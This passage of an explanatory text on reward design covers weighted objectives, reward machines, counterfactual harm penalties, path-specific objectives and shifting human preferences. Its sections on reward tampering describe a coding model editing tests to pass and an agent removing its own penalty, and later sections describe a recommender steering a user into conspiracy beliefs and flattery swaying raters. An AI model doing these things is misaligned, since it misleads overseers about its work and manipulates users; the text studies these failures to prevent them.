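Suppose the taxi can take one of three routes, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for speed and comfort. Most passengers would probably choose the compromise. If speed has a weight of w, between 0 and 1, and comfort has a weight of 1 − w, the routes score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. At least one of the first two scores is always 5 or more, so no value of w gives the compromise the highest score.

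| Route (speed, comfort) | Equal weights | Weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Weights 0.3 and 0.7 | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 5 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| (0, 10) | 5 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The last column is also a single number, and choosing by it leads to the compromise. The problem here comes from the weighted sum, not from using one number.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about rules that depend only on averages. If the taxi tosses a coin to choose between the two extreme routes, its average scores are (5, 5), which beats the compromise on both objectives. A designer who cares about the averages should therefore prefer the coin toss, while one who wants every ride to be tolerable should prefer the compromise and can get it by rewarding the lower of the two scores.

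The reward is harder to write when scores add up over many steps. Suppose a ride has two legs, one scoring (10, 0) and the other (0, 10). The totals are balanced at (10, 10), but a reward equal to the lower score on each leg is zero both times. A reward for balance over the whole ride must depend on the totals so far, which a Markov reward can do only if the state includes them.

### Attitudes to risk

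Many people would take a certain $900,000 over a 50% chance of $2,000,000, even though the gamble is worth more on average. Economists usually model this by maximising the average of a concave function of the amount, one that flattens out as the amount grows. With a square root, for example, a certain return of 5 is worth 2.24, while a 50% chance of 11 is worth only 1.66.

Skalse and Abate proved that no new reward function can build such caution into the return if γ is at least 0.5, as it nearly always is in practice. If two Markov rewards rank all possible trajectories in the same order, their returns can differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant, so a new reward cannot flatten the return.

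The square root shows why, if we leave discounting aside. The first payment of 1 raises the square root of the total by 1, but the second raises it by only 0.41. A Markov reward must be the same for the same step both times, because it doesn't depend on what the agent has already earned.

The proof covers every possible sequence of states and actions, including those that cannot occur in a particular environment. In a known environment shaped like a tree, where only one route leads to each state, a designer can transform the return in any way, because the state already reveals everything that has happened. Skalse and Abate consider this exception unimportant, because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment and the reward would stop working in a different one.

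Bowling and colleagues describe a related case in which the agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses whether to receive 0 or 1 next. The objective is the average total minus c times the variance of the total. An agent that always chooses 1 has an average total of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. An agent that chooses the opposite of what it first received always ends with a total of 1. The second agent does better when c is above 2, but it must remember the first number to choose the opposite one.

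### What the agent could do

An instruction such as "always be able to return to the start" requires only that the agent *could* go back. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, after the philosophical term for facts about what is possible or necessary. They define a modal reward function as one that takes the environment's transition rules as an input, along with the state and the action.

For a modal task in any one environment, some ordinary reward provably ranks policies exactly as the modal reward does. But no ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the modal reward's dependence on the transition rules makes no real difference. For example, suppose a robot is told never to enter a room it can't leave, and it steps into a storeroom. In one building the door opens from both sides, and in another it locks behind the robot. An ordinary reward function gives the same reward for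 this step in both buildings, although the step breaks the instruction only in the second.

A designer who knows which doors lock can write a suitable reward for each building. Skalse and Abate object that this means listing every state from which the robot can get back, and that reinforcement learning is meant for environments that nobody has mapped. They also argue that modal tasks could make an agent trained in simulation safer in the real world. The agent would learn to avoid states from which an accident could quickly follow, which would help because the risk may be higher in the real world than in the simulation.

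The obstacle here is missing information. A modal reward function still returns a single number, but it has access to the transition rules, much as objectives that use counterfactuals need information about what would have happened otherwise.

### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

These limits bear on a much broader claim. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that all the abilities that make up intelligence, including knowledge, learning and perception, serve the single end of collecting as much reward as possible. In one illustration, an agent earns +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn to use tools, understand how waves move pebbles, and persuade people to help. They reply to the question of multiple objectives that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of them. They also argue that a solution to the general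 problem of maximising reward will cover the special cases.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Scalar Reward is Not Enough*, restate a longer reply published the year before. They object that weighted combinations rule out some solutions, as in the taxi example. They also argue that the problem with several rewards is the more general one, because a single number is a list of length one, so an agent built for lists can handle single numbers, but not the other way round. They say an agent that receives separate rewards can also learn about objectives that don't currently matter to it, so it can adjust faster if their weights change. They add that animals have many separate drives, and that designers will usually find it easier to specify several rewards than one that covers everything.

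Their final objection is about safety. They compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a very capable AI pursues one trivial goal at the expense of everything else. They propose that an agent learn a set of policies for different trade-offs. An overseer would then review the results of the chosen policy and adjust the trade-off.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Silver and colleagues make a claim about where abilities come from, and the taxi example does not refute it, because an agent could become highly intelligent while pursuing a badly chosen goal. Vamplew and colleagues accept that possibility but argue that scalar rewards would still be inadequate for building AI that serves human interests. Course slides from McGill University, also titled *Reward is Enough*, suggest "Interaction + Goals are enough" as a better title,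 which would leave open what form the goals take.

The pebble collector is dangerous because its reward counts only pebbles. A second reward for people's safety would help only if the designer thought to include it, and a designer who thought of safety could instead subtract harm from the single reward. The problem in this example is that the designer specified the wrong reward. The argument about changing weights is stronger, because separate rewards preserve information that is lost when they are summed. But an agent with separate rewards still needs a rule for choosing between policies, as Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge. Whether designers find several rewards easier to specify is an empirical question, and they argue the point in their reply without testing it.

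### Adding memory to the state

The usual reply to the impossibility theorems is to put the relevant part of the history into the state. In the two-state world, if the state also records the agent's last action, a penalty of 1 for each change of action makes aa and bb better than ab and ba. The theorem of Abel and colleagues still holds, because they deliberately hold the state fixed and consider only what Alice can express with the states she has.

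In principle, this remedy covers every goal that satisfies the first four axioms. Bowling and colleagues point out that the reward for a step can be how much the step raises the utility of the history so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. In the taxi example, the reward for each leg would be the increase in the lower of the two running totals. For a cautious investor, it would be the increase in the square root of the money earned.

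Memory does not repair a goal that violates independence. The delivery robot's limit applies to an average over many possible days, and no record of one day contains that average. Memory helps only partly with the variance penalty. An agent that remembers the first payment can learn to choose the opposite, but a single number per step still cannot express the full ranking. With c = 1, a certain 10 beats a certain 9. If each option instead carries a 50% chance of getting nothing, the 10 scores 5 − 25 = −20 and the 9 scores 4.5 − 20.25 = −15.75, so the preference reverses.

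#### Reward machines

Rather than storing the whole history, a designer can store only what the task needs. A reward machine, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed, is a small diagram of stages with rules for moving between them. Events in the environment trigger the moves, and each move pays a reward. Suppose a robot has to fetch a parcel and then take it to a desk, without ever stepping on a wet floor:

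| Current stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No parcel | Robot reaches the parcel | Carrying | 0 |
| Carrying | Robot reaches the desk | Delivered | 1 |
| No parcel or carrying | Robot steps on the wet floor | Failed | 0 |

Nothing else changes the stage or gives a reward, and the episode ends when the robot has delivered the parcel or failed. Reaching the desk gives a reward of 1 only if the robot has the parcel, so the reward depends on the stage as well as the robot's position. With both included in the state, the reward is Markov again and ordinary learning algorithms apply. On a grid of 25 cells, the two active stages give the agent 50 states to learn about instead of 25.

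#### Temporal logic

The designer can write the same task as a formula in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The parcel task becomes "always not on the wet floor, and eventually at the parcel and from then on eventually at the desk". For tasks that finish within an episode, a program can translate the formula into stages like those in the table, so the designer doesn't have to work them out by hand. The program can then give a reward when the robot satisfies the formula.

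Linear temporal logic can describe only what actually happens along a trajectory. As Skalse and Abate note, it therefore cannot express modal tasks such as staying able to return to the start. Computation tree logic can express many of these tasks because its formulas also cover the different ways events could continue. But checking whether such a formula is true still requires knowing or estimating the transition rules.

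#### What memory costs

Memory multiplies the number of states. If a robot has to visit ten rooms in any order, it needs to remember which ones it has visited, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities. On the 25-cell grid, that makes 25,600 states. Two running totals that can each be any whole number from 0 to 100 require 10,201 copies of every state. Remembering the full history requires far more, since an agent with four moves has about a trillion possible action sequences after 20 steps. Neural networks can generalise across similar states, which reduces the problem, but the agent still needs enough experience to learn which differences matter.

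The agent also needs access to the memory. If the reward depends on whether the robot is carrying a parcel but its observations do not show this, the robot will sometimes get a reward at the desk and sometimes not, for no reason the agent can detect. A reward machine also needs some way to recognise events. If it relies on a faulty wet-floor sensor, it has the same weakness as the dirt sensor on Osei's cleaning robot.

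For language models, the state usually includes much of this memory already, because it is the whole text so far, including the model's earlier actions. A reward at the end can depend on all of those actions, so the same-action task would pose no difficulty. Limits on averages would still be a problem, and so would events outside the text, such as changes to a file that the model never displayed.

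### Rewards as a language for goals

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, suggest treating reward functions as expressions in a language. The numbers are the syntax, or form, and the ordering of policies they produce is the semantics, or meaning. A reward of 7 has no meaning on its own. Doubling every reward changes the numbers but not the preferences, much as an active and a passive sentence can describe the same event. Potential-based shaping also changes the rewards but keeps the optimal behaviour.

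They informally summarize the 2021 theorem as showing that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward expresses. This is stronger than the original theorem. An environment with only one state is a counterexample, because the designer can give a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest.

Markov reward is one of many languages for expressing goals. Abel and Ho compare about a dozen, including constrained goals, temporal logic and programs that compute rewards, and judge these three more expressive than Markov reward. The main appeal of Markov reward is that it makes computation easy. An algorithm can compute the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it. Much of reinforcement learning relies on this method, called dynamic programming. A more expressive language may lose some of that convenience, although temporal logic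 keeps it by including the history in the state.

They also ask how goals combine. In one of their examples, a rat wants a big piece of cheese at the far end of a space and a small piece off to one side. In a second situation, the small piece is on the other side. Averaging the best routes for the two situations produces a straight line to the big cheese that misses both small pieces. Combining the goals before planning produces a route that collects all three. Training two agents separately and blending their behaviour can fail in the same way. A designer who wants both goals has to combine them before training, which requires choosing a rule for trading one off against the other.

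## Theory: rewards that ignore how an outcome was caused

People often judge an action by how it led to an outcome, not just by the outcome. When a patient dies, most people would judge the doctor differently depending on whether the disease or the doctor's drug was the cause. An ordinary reward function does not depend on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

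### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. Both treatments have an 80% recovery rate, so a reward of 1 for recovery and 0 for death ranks them equally.

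Richens and colleagues write that doctors systematically favour treatment 1. They cite no survey for this, but their explanation is plausible. No patient on treatment 1 would have done better without it, while treatment 2 kills some people who would have recovered on their own. If the allergy has nothing to do with natural recovery, these people are half of the 20% who are allergic, or 10% of all patients.

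Working out who would have recovered requires a structural causal model. In such a model, a function computes each variable from its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything else that affects it. Here the noise consists of three hidden traits, which are independent of each other:

- Half of all patients are robust and recover if untreated.
- 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and recover on it only if they are robust.
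- 20% are allergic to treatment 2 and die if they take it. Everyone else recovers on it.

A patient's traits determine what happens under each option. To answer a counterfactual question, we infer the possible traits from the actual outcome, then change the treatment and apply the functions again. Someone who died on treatment 2 must have been allergic, but we learn nothing about whether they were robust, so there is a 50% chance that they would have lived without treatment. Someone who died on treatment 1 cannot have been robust, so they would also have died without treatment.

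### A penalty for harm

Richens and colleagues measure harm against a default action, which in this example is to give no treatment. If action a leads to outcome y, the harm is

h(a, y) = the average of max(0, U(default) − U(a, y))

where U is the person's utility. The average runs over what could have happened to the same person under the default, given what actually happened. The maximum with zero means that only losses count as harm. Benefit has the same definition with the subtraction reversed.

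Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the gain in expected utility over the default. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept an extra unit of harm for anything more than one extra unit of benefit. To make it more careful, Richens and colleagues replace U with the harm-penalised utility

V = U − λh

where λ is the agent's harm aversion. The agent now needs 1 + λ units of benefit to make up for each unit of harm. With λ = 1, and with recovery worth 1 and death worth 0, the options compare as follows:

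| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who recover | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Patients who recover only because of the treatment | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Patients who die only because of the treatment | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Expected U − λh | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Treatment 2 both saves and kills more people than treatment 1. The penalty therefore encodes a moral judgement that saving one patient does not fully make up for killing another.

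An ordinary reward could produce the same ranking here if the designer gave 1 for recovery, −0.5 for a death on treatment 2 and 0 for any other death. Treatment 2 would then average 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7, as in the table. The designer would have done the causal reasoning in advance and built the result into the reward, which works as long as the causes stay the same.

### When the causes change but the statistics do not

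Suppose the manufacturer reformulates both drugs so that each now works as the other used to. The recovery rates are still 50%, 80% and 80%. The stored reward still penalises deaths on treatment 2, which no longer harms anyone, so it favours treatment 1, which now kills 10% of patients who would have lived. Retraining on new patients does not help, because the new recovery data look exactly like the old.

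Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call an objective factual if it is the average of some function of the context, action and outcome, and an action strictly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Their theorem is that for any factual objective, some change in how outcomes arise will make a strictly harmful action optimal, even if the agent retrains afterwards. By contrast, the harm-penalised utility never does this if λ is above zero.

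The theorem assumes that no hidden factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome. It also assumes that outcomes matter enough to the person that, for the default and two other actions, the best outcome of each is better than the worst outcome of either of the other two.

The reformulated drugs illustrate the proof. A factual objective gives each treatment the same average score before and after the change. If it favours one treatment, that treatment is strictly harmful in one of the two situations. If it scores them equally, it allows the harmful choice in both.

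The theorem is weaker than it sounds. Its proof compares pairs of options that exclude the default, and there is an exception when the default is available. For example, a reward of 1 for withholding treatment (the default) and 0 for anything else is factual and favours an action that causes no harm by definition, though such a reward is useless. Also, an action with strictly the highest expected utility cannot be strictly harmful, so an agent that maximises the person's own utility can fail this test only in a tie. Finally, the theorem shows that a damaging change exists, not that it is likely. The harm-penalised utility still works after such a change only if the agent has a correct causal model of the new situation. With the old model, the agent would make the same mistake as one using the stored reward.

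### Investments and drug doses

A reward that penalises risk to prevent harm also ignores who caused the risk. In another example from Richens and colleagues, Alice invests $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80.

An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20, so a $100 loss would become a $2,000 loss. One that also penalises variance never picks the free $10, however large the penalty. It rescales or cancels the investment instead, because the penalty also applies to the risk Alice had already chosen to take. This result depends on the numbers, and an assistant with a suitable variance penalty would accept a free $12. An assistant that penalises harm, measured against leaving her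 investment alone, takes the free $10 if λ is above about 12. With a smaller λ, it still multiplies the investment by 20.

Richens and colleagues also applied their measure to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a published model, fitted to data from randomised trials, that predicts how much a patient's symptoms improve at each dose. Without a harm penalty, the best dose was 19.3 mg a day. With a penalty of λ = 100, it was 17.3 mg. A doctor could halve the expected harm by giving up 0.2% of the expected improvement, or reduce it by 90% by giving up 2%.

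These percentages represent small absolute amounts. The formula and parameters in the paper's appendix give an expected harm of about 0.005 points on the symptom scale at 19.3 mg, against an expected improvement of about 10.4 points. Because the expected harm is so small, it takes a λ of 100 to lower the dose by 2 mg. The utility also leaves out side effects, so "harm" here means only having worse symptoms than without the drug. No trial can check these figures directly, because the same patient cannot both take the drug and not take it.

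### Disputes over what counts as harm

The measure depends heavily on the default action. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) imagine a doctor who prescribes the standard drug, and the patient has a rare and severe allergic reaction. If the default is to follow clinical guidelines, the doctor took the default action, so the measured harm is zero, which seems wrong. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline for comparison, not a judgement about what the doctor should have done. Here the natural baseline is giving no drug.

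Beckers and colleagues instead use a default utility, which is the level a person could reasonably expect. An action can harm someone only if it leaves them below that level. Failing to tip a waiter is then harmful in the United States but not in countries where waiters do not expect tips. Both approaches need a standard that does not come from the causal facts.

#### Backup causes

Comparing with the default can also miss harm when another cause would have produced the same outcome. In an example that Beckers and colleagues take from the philosophical literature, Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so by a simple comparison the heart attack did not harm him. Beckers and colleagues use a more elaborate definition of causation, which lets them hold some actual facts fixed when they ask what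 would have happened. If we hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill Batman and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack harmed him.

Richens and colleagues handle such cases by measuring harm along selected causal paths. Beckers and colleagues object that modellers can tailor the result unless there is a rule for selecting paths. Two of Richens and colleagues' own examples support this objection. In one, a thief steals $1 from Bob, which stops a second thief from stealing $2. In the other, Alice shoots Bob painlessly because a captor is about to torture him to death. The two examples have the same causal model, but Richens and colleagues count only the theft as harm, because they include different paths in each. They see these as two types of harm, each relevant to a different question. A designer who wants to penalise harm still has to choose between them.

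The more elaborate definition also gives odd results. Richens and colleagues describe a case in which an officer does not try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper then shoots the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sniper would have shot the soldier instead. If we hold fixed the fact that the second sniper did not fire, the officer's inaction counts as a cause of the death, and therefore as harm, even though the soldier would have died either way.

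#### The treatments again

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, recalculate the harm from the two treatments by comparing each with all the alternatives, not just with no treatment. The harm from treatment 1 is 16%, because four-fifths of the 20% of patients who die on it would have survived on treatment 2. Everyone who dies on treatment 2 counts as harmed, because the drug killed them before the disease could, so its harm is 20%.

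Both methods rank treatment 1 as less harmful, but only one classifies it as harmful at all. Richens and colleagues object that people normally call such a drug less effective for some patients, not harmful to them. The wider comparison could also make a harmless drug count as harmful when somebody invents another one.

Beckers and colleagues also object that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so doing nothing would be better than treatment 2. That is true for an agent that only minimises harm. For an agent that maximises U − λh, no treatment scores higher than treatment 2 only if λ is above 3.

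#### Russian roulette and circular rankings

Some statisticians reject counterfactual penalties altogether. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, consider a choice between a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. Anyone who has to play should choose the second gun. Suppose the first gun is the default and each gun's outcome is independent of the other's. Switching to the second gun raises the survival rate from 35/42 to 36/42, but it also kills 5/42 of all players who would have survived with the first gun. With any λ above 0.2, the deadlier gun therefore scores higher. (Gelman and Mikhaeil use a different penalty that leads to the same choice.) One of their remedies is to treat each player's survival as a probability rather than a fixed fact, and to average over the chance in each outcome before evaluating the utility.

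Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that a choice based on the same numbers can be reasonable in another setting. Suppose 5/6 of defendants avoid rearrest if a judge releases them, and 6/7 do if the judge requires cash bail. If the outcomes under release and bail are again independent, bail prevents a rearrest in 14% of cases and causes a rearrest in 12%. A judge who thinks it worse for the state to cause harm than to fail to prevent it could reasonably choose release.

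They also prove that such preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, provided the preferences cover what would happen under every option and not just the actual result. A counterfactual penalty can therefore be coherent without being wise for every decision. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) points out that when the outcome is death, counterfactual policies will generally let more people die than policies chosen for their results alone.

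Sawant and Stensrud (2025) show in *Counterfactual Harm* that another way of counting harm can rank treatments in a circle. They compare hypothetical tuberculosis treatments by whether more patients would do better or worse on one than on the other. By this measure, strong antibiotics are at least as good as no treatment, and weak antibiotics are at least as good as strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. The method ignores the size of each harm and changes the baseline for every comparison. U − λh avoids such circles if the default stays fixed, because each treatment then gets a single score.

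#### What trials cannot measure

A trial shows how many patients recover on each treatment, but not what would have happened to the same patient on a different one. If 50% of patients recover untreated and 80% recover on a drug, the share who die because of the drug but would have lived without it could be anywhere from 0% to 20% of all patients. This range is the same for both treatments in the original example, so even a perfect trial of recovery rates could not distinguish them.

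When the causal model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper bound on harm. Both treatments then score 0.8 − 0.2λ, and an agent with λ above 1.5 withholds both, even though treatment 1 harms nobody.

It would be better to test patients for the allergy, if a test could detect it. Doctors could give treatment 1 to allergic patients and treatment 2 to everyone else. Then 96% of patients would recover, and the treatments would harm nobody. An agent with the test results could learn this policy from a reward for recovery alone.

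### Causal influence diagrams and reward tampering

Designers can also ask, before any training, what an agent could gain by influencing some part of its environment. A causal influence diagram helps answer this by showing the agent's actions, the rewards and the other relevant variables, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses a test that Everitt and colleagues published in 2021. For a single decision, an agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a directed path leads from the action through that variable to the reward.

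For example, consider a model that writes a program and earns a reward for each test the program passes. If the model can also edit the tests, the diagram has two paths:

action → program → reward

action → tests → reward

The second path means that the model may be able to gain by editing the tests. This is reward tampering, in which an agent changes the process that produces its reward instead of doing the task. (It differs from exploiting a reward model misled by spurious features, where the process itself stays intact.)

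A path shows only that an incentive is possible, since editing the tests, for example, might be too difficult to be worthwhile. The absence of a path is stronger evidence, because it rules out the incentive in every environment that fits the diagram. Making the test files read-only removes the arrow from the action to the tests. Scoring the program with a separate, protected copy of the tests removes the arrow from the original tests to the reward. Neither measure works if the model can get around the protection, because the diagram then omits a real causal link.

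A penalty for tampering might not solve the problem. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, an agent that can change its reward function may be able to remove the penalty too.

### Path-specific objectives

Sometimes a designer cannot remove a path from the environment but can stop the agent from earning reward through it. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. There are two routes, and a person beside a river is blocking the shorter one.

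| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Push the person | Person falls in, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

The diagram again has two paths:

action → route → reward

action → person's position → reward

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way, for a total of 10. A path-specific objective counts only the effects that do not pass through the person's position. To calculate it, the designer

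1. chooses the variable that the agent should not use as a means, here the person's position;
2. estimates what that variable would be under some default behaviour, here that the person stays on the path;
3. scores each plan as if the variable had that value, whatever the agent did to it.

Pushing the person in and then taking the short way now scores 0, because in the calculation the person still blocks it. The long way scores 1, so the agent takes it. If the person falls in by accident, the calculation starts from the new position, and the agent takes the short way.

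Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough penalty for pushing would also work here, but they designed the method for variables that are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, such as people's political beliefs. The method also covers several earlier proposals against reward tampering. In the tests example, the designer would score every program with the original tests, even if the model had changed them.

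The method removes the gain from influencing a variable but adds no penalty for doing so. Suppose the short way were open but so narrow that anyone using it would knock the person into the river. Its score would be 10 even with the person held in place, so the agent would take it. A harm penalty based on the person's utility would count the fall, and Richens and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

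Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the variable to be stable, meaning that unintended influence on it is unlikely to do damage. They tested path-specific objectives in a simulated recommendation system where users grow more interested in whatever they see. The objectives slowed the change in users' tastes with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations changed tastes somewhat. Experiments alone generally cannot measure these effects over more than one step, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

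### Whether a single number loses the cause

The reformulated drugs can be used to test the claim that scalar rewards lose causal information. Suppose a designer replaced the single reward with a hundred numbers, each calculated from the patient's context, treatment and outcome. Each number would have the same average before and after the reformulation, so no rule for combining those averages could detect the change. The harm-penalised utility is a single number and can detect it, because it is calculated using a correct causal model. For tasks with many steps, Richens and colleagues subtract λh from the reward at each step, and the result is still a scalar.

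The kind of information missing varies. In the example of the tampered tests, a log of file changes would supply it. In the example of the treatments, even a complete record of what happened to every patient would not show who would have lived without the drug. Giving the reward function the environment's transition probabilities, as Skalse and Abate's modal rewards do, would not be enough either, because the reformulation leaves those probabilities unchanged.

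Keeping separate numbers for benefit and harm would make λ easier to change later, as Vamplew and colleagues argue for weights in general. But the designer would still need a causal model to calculate the harm, and would need to choose the default action and which causal paths count.

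## Theory: changing preferences and changing environments

The theory of harm penalties treats a person's utility function as fixed, and the theorems about expressing goals treat the goal in the same way. But a reward that fitted when the designer wrote it can stop fitting later. Researchers call this drift, a word that covers three different situations:

- People change by themselves. A user who wanted short answers comes to prefer detailed ones.
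- The agent changes people. A recommender system shows a user conspiracy videos until the user wants more of them.
- The environment changes. A robot's owner wants what they always wanted, but the robot meets a kind of ground that the owner never thought about when writing the reward.

When people's preferences change on their own, newer data can correct the reward function. But if the agent caused the change, the newer data reflects its influence, and retraining on that data rewards the agent for having exerted it. A user's ratings may look the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, a designer needs to know what the user would have come to want if the agent had not influenced them.

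### Decision processes with changing rewards

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process to people whose preferences change. Its dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, meaning everything that affects how they evaluate the agent's actions, such as tastes, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′). The transition rule gives the probability of the next state s′ and the next cognitive state θ′, given the current s and θ and the agent's action a. An action can therefore change the person's reward function as well as the state of the world.

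A policy influences the person if θ develops differently under that policy than it would if the agent did nothing. The process is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal under every θ the person could reach.

Their main example has a user, Bob, with two cognitive states. At each step the system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his ordinary state. Bob scores being shown conspiracy theories at −100 in his ordinary state and +100 as a believer. We can assume that doing nothing is worth 0 to him in both states.

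Suppose the system maximises *real-time reward*, where Bob scores each step as he is at that step. The first conspiracy costs 100, but it turns Bob into a believer, and each later one earns 100. Over H steps the total is

−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

Doing nothing yields a total reward of 0, so influencing Bob yields more whenever there are more than two steps. Over ten steps, it yields 800. With infinitely many steps and a discount factor γ, influencing him yields more reward than doing nothing whenever γ is above 0.5. The system can learn to do this without an objective that refers to Bob's beliefs, because his reactions are part of the environment it learns to exploit.

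The *initial reward* scores every step by Bob's judgment at the start. If Bob starts in his ordinary state, the system leaves him alone. But if he starts as a believer, every conspiracy counts as +100 for ever. When he stops believing by chance, the optimal policy is to turn him back into a believer, even though he now scores that at −100. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining on Bob's latest preferences may not undo it, because if the system has kept him a believer, he will ask for more conspiracies.

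Maximising the initial reward can also push people away from the preferences it came from. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would make him unhappy. An assistant that maximises his initial reward encourages him to become one. He then hates the life, scoring it at −10 per step, but the assistant keeps encouraging him.

### Eight answers to the same question

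Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgment scores each step. Their definitions give the following optimal behaviour in Bob's case, if there are at least three steps:

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Bob starts ordinary | Bob starts as a believer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each step | Shows conspiracies | Shows conspiracies |
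| Final reward | Bob's at the end | Shows conspiracies | Shows conspiracies |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | Does nothing | Shows conspiracies |
| Natural shifts | Bob's at each step, as he would have been without the system | Does nothing | Shows one, then stops |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at each step, with influence forbidden | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Myopic reward | Bob's at each step, ignoring later steps | Does nothing | Shows conspiracies |
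| Privileged reward | Whichever Bob the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every possible Bob's | Does nothing | Does nothing |

The final reward is appealing because people often judge better in hindsight, but it gives the system the most freedom to change the preferences it is judged by. Even with a single step, showing Bob a conspiracy theory is optimal, because he believes it by the time he judges it. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human comparisons resembles this objective, because people judge an answer after reading it, and flattery can sway them.

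The natural shifts objective lets people develop, but only as they would have without the system. Carroll and colleagues place the path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues in this group. Natural shifts still leads the would-be poet into a life he hates, because without the assistant he would have wanted that life. The privileged reward has the same result if the designer privileges his original ambition.

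Myopic reward, which counts only the current step, removes any gain from *future* changes in the person, but it fails in another example. Clickbait earns a high reward now and lowers the user's trust in later recommendations. A myopic system always chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead avoids it. No horizon is safe in general, because a longer one lets the system account for the later downsides of influence but also gives it time to influence people in slower ways and gain reward from doing so.

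#### The cautious criterion

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to allow influence that is clearly good. It requires a policy to be *unambiguously desirable*, meaning that the policy scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reachable reward function. The policy must also be Pareto efficient among those that meet this condition, so that no other qualifying policy is better under one reward function without being worse under another.

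Suppose a tutoring program can follow three plans. Relative to no tutoring, the student's present self scores them at +3, +1 and −1, and the self she could become scores them at +5, +8 and +20. The criterion rules out the third plan, however large its later benefits, because her present self would rather have no tutor. It allows the other two but does not rank them.

A drawback of giving every possible self a veto is that some of those selves would exist only if the system behaved badly. If a program could turn a student into someone who despises learning, that hypothetical student could block ordinary lessons. In many settings, including Bob's, doing nothing is the only policy that no possible self would veto. Carroll and colleagues suggest that designers should then ask whether to build the system at all.

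### Why a larger state does not settle it

Adding memory to the state made it possible to express goals such as always taking the same action. One could try the same remedy here by making θ part of the state. The reward would then be Markov again and still a single number.

But the designer now has to choose the reward for showing a conspiracy to a believer. A reward of +100 gives the real-time objective, and −100 gives the privileged objective with ordinary Bob as the judge. Both are valid reward functions with full access to Bob's state of mind, so the larger state lets the designer write down either answer but doesn't determine which is right.

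The numbers also don't determine whether the system should influence Bob. Suppose the action is to take him running. He hates the first run (−100), but once he is a runner he loves it (+100). The decision process is identical to the one in the conspiracy example, yet many people would now want the system to influence him. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with alternative stories for the conspiracy example, and conclude that the mathematical structure is sometimes not enough to identify the right objective.

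Here the true reward is itself in dispute, whereas in the +20 pit example the designer had a clear intention and wrote down the wrong number. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows every θ and how each one changes, so better measurement would not resolve the dispute. They note that their formalism leaves out preferences about being influenced. Bob might accept a change of mind caused by evidence but reject the same change caused by repetition. A reward function that scored changes in θ could represent this, but someone would have to decide which changes are legitimate.

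Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose to make those changes the main object of design. They describe preferences as layered, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. They also argue that people partly construct their preferences by acting and choosing. For example, after a difficult choice, people often value the option they picked more than they did before. Asking people about their preferences also influences them, since people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate.

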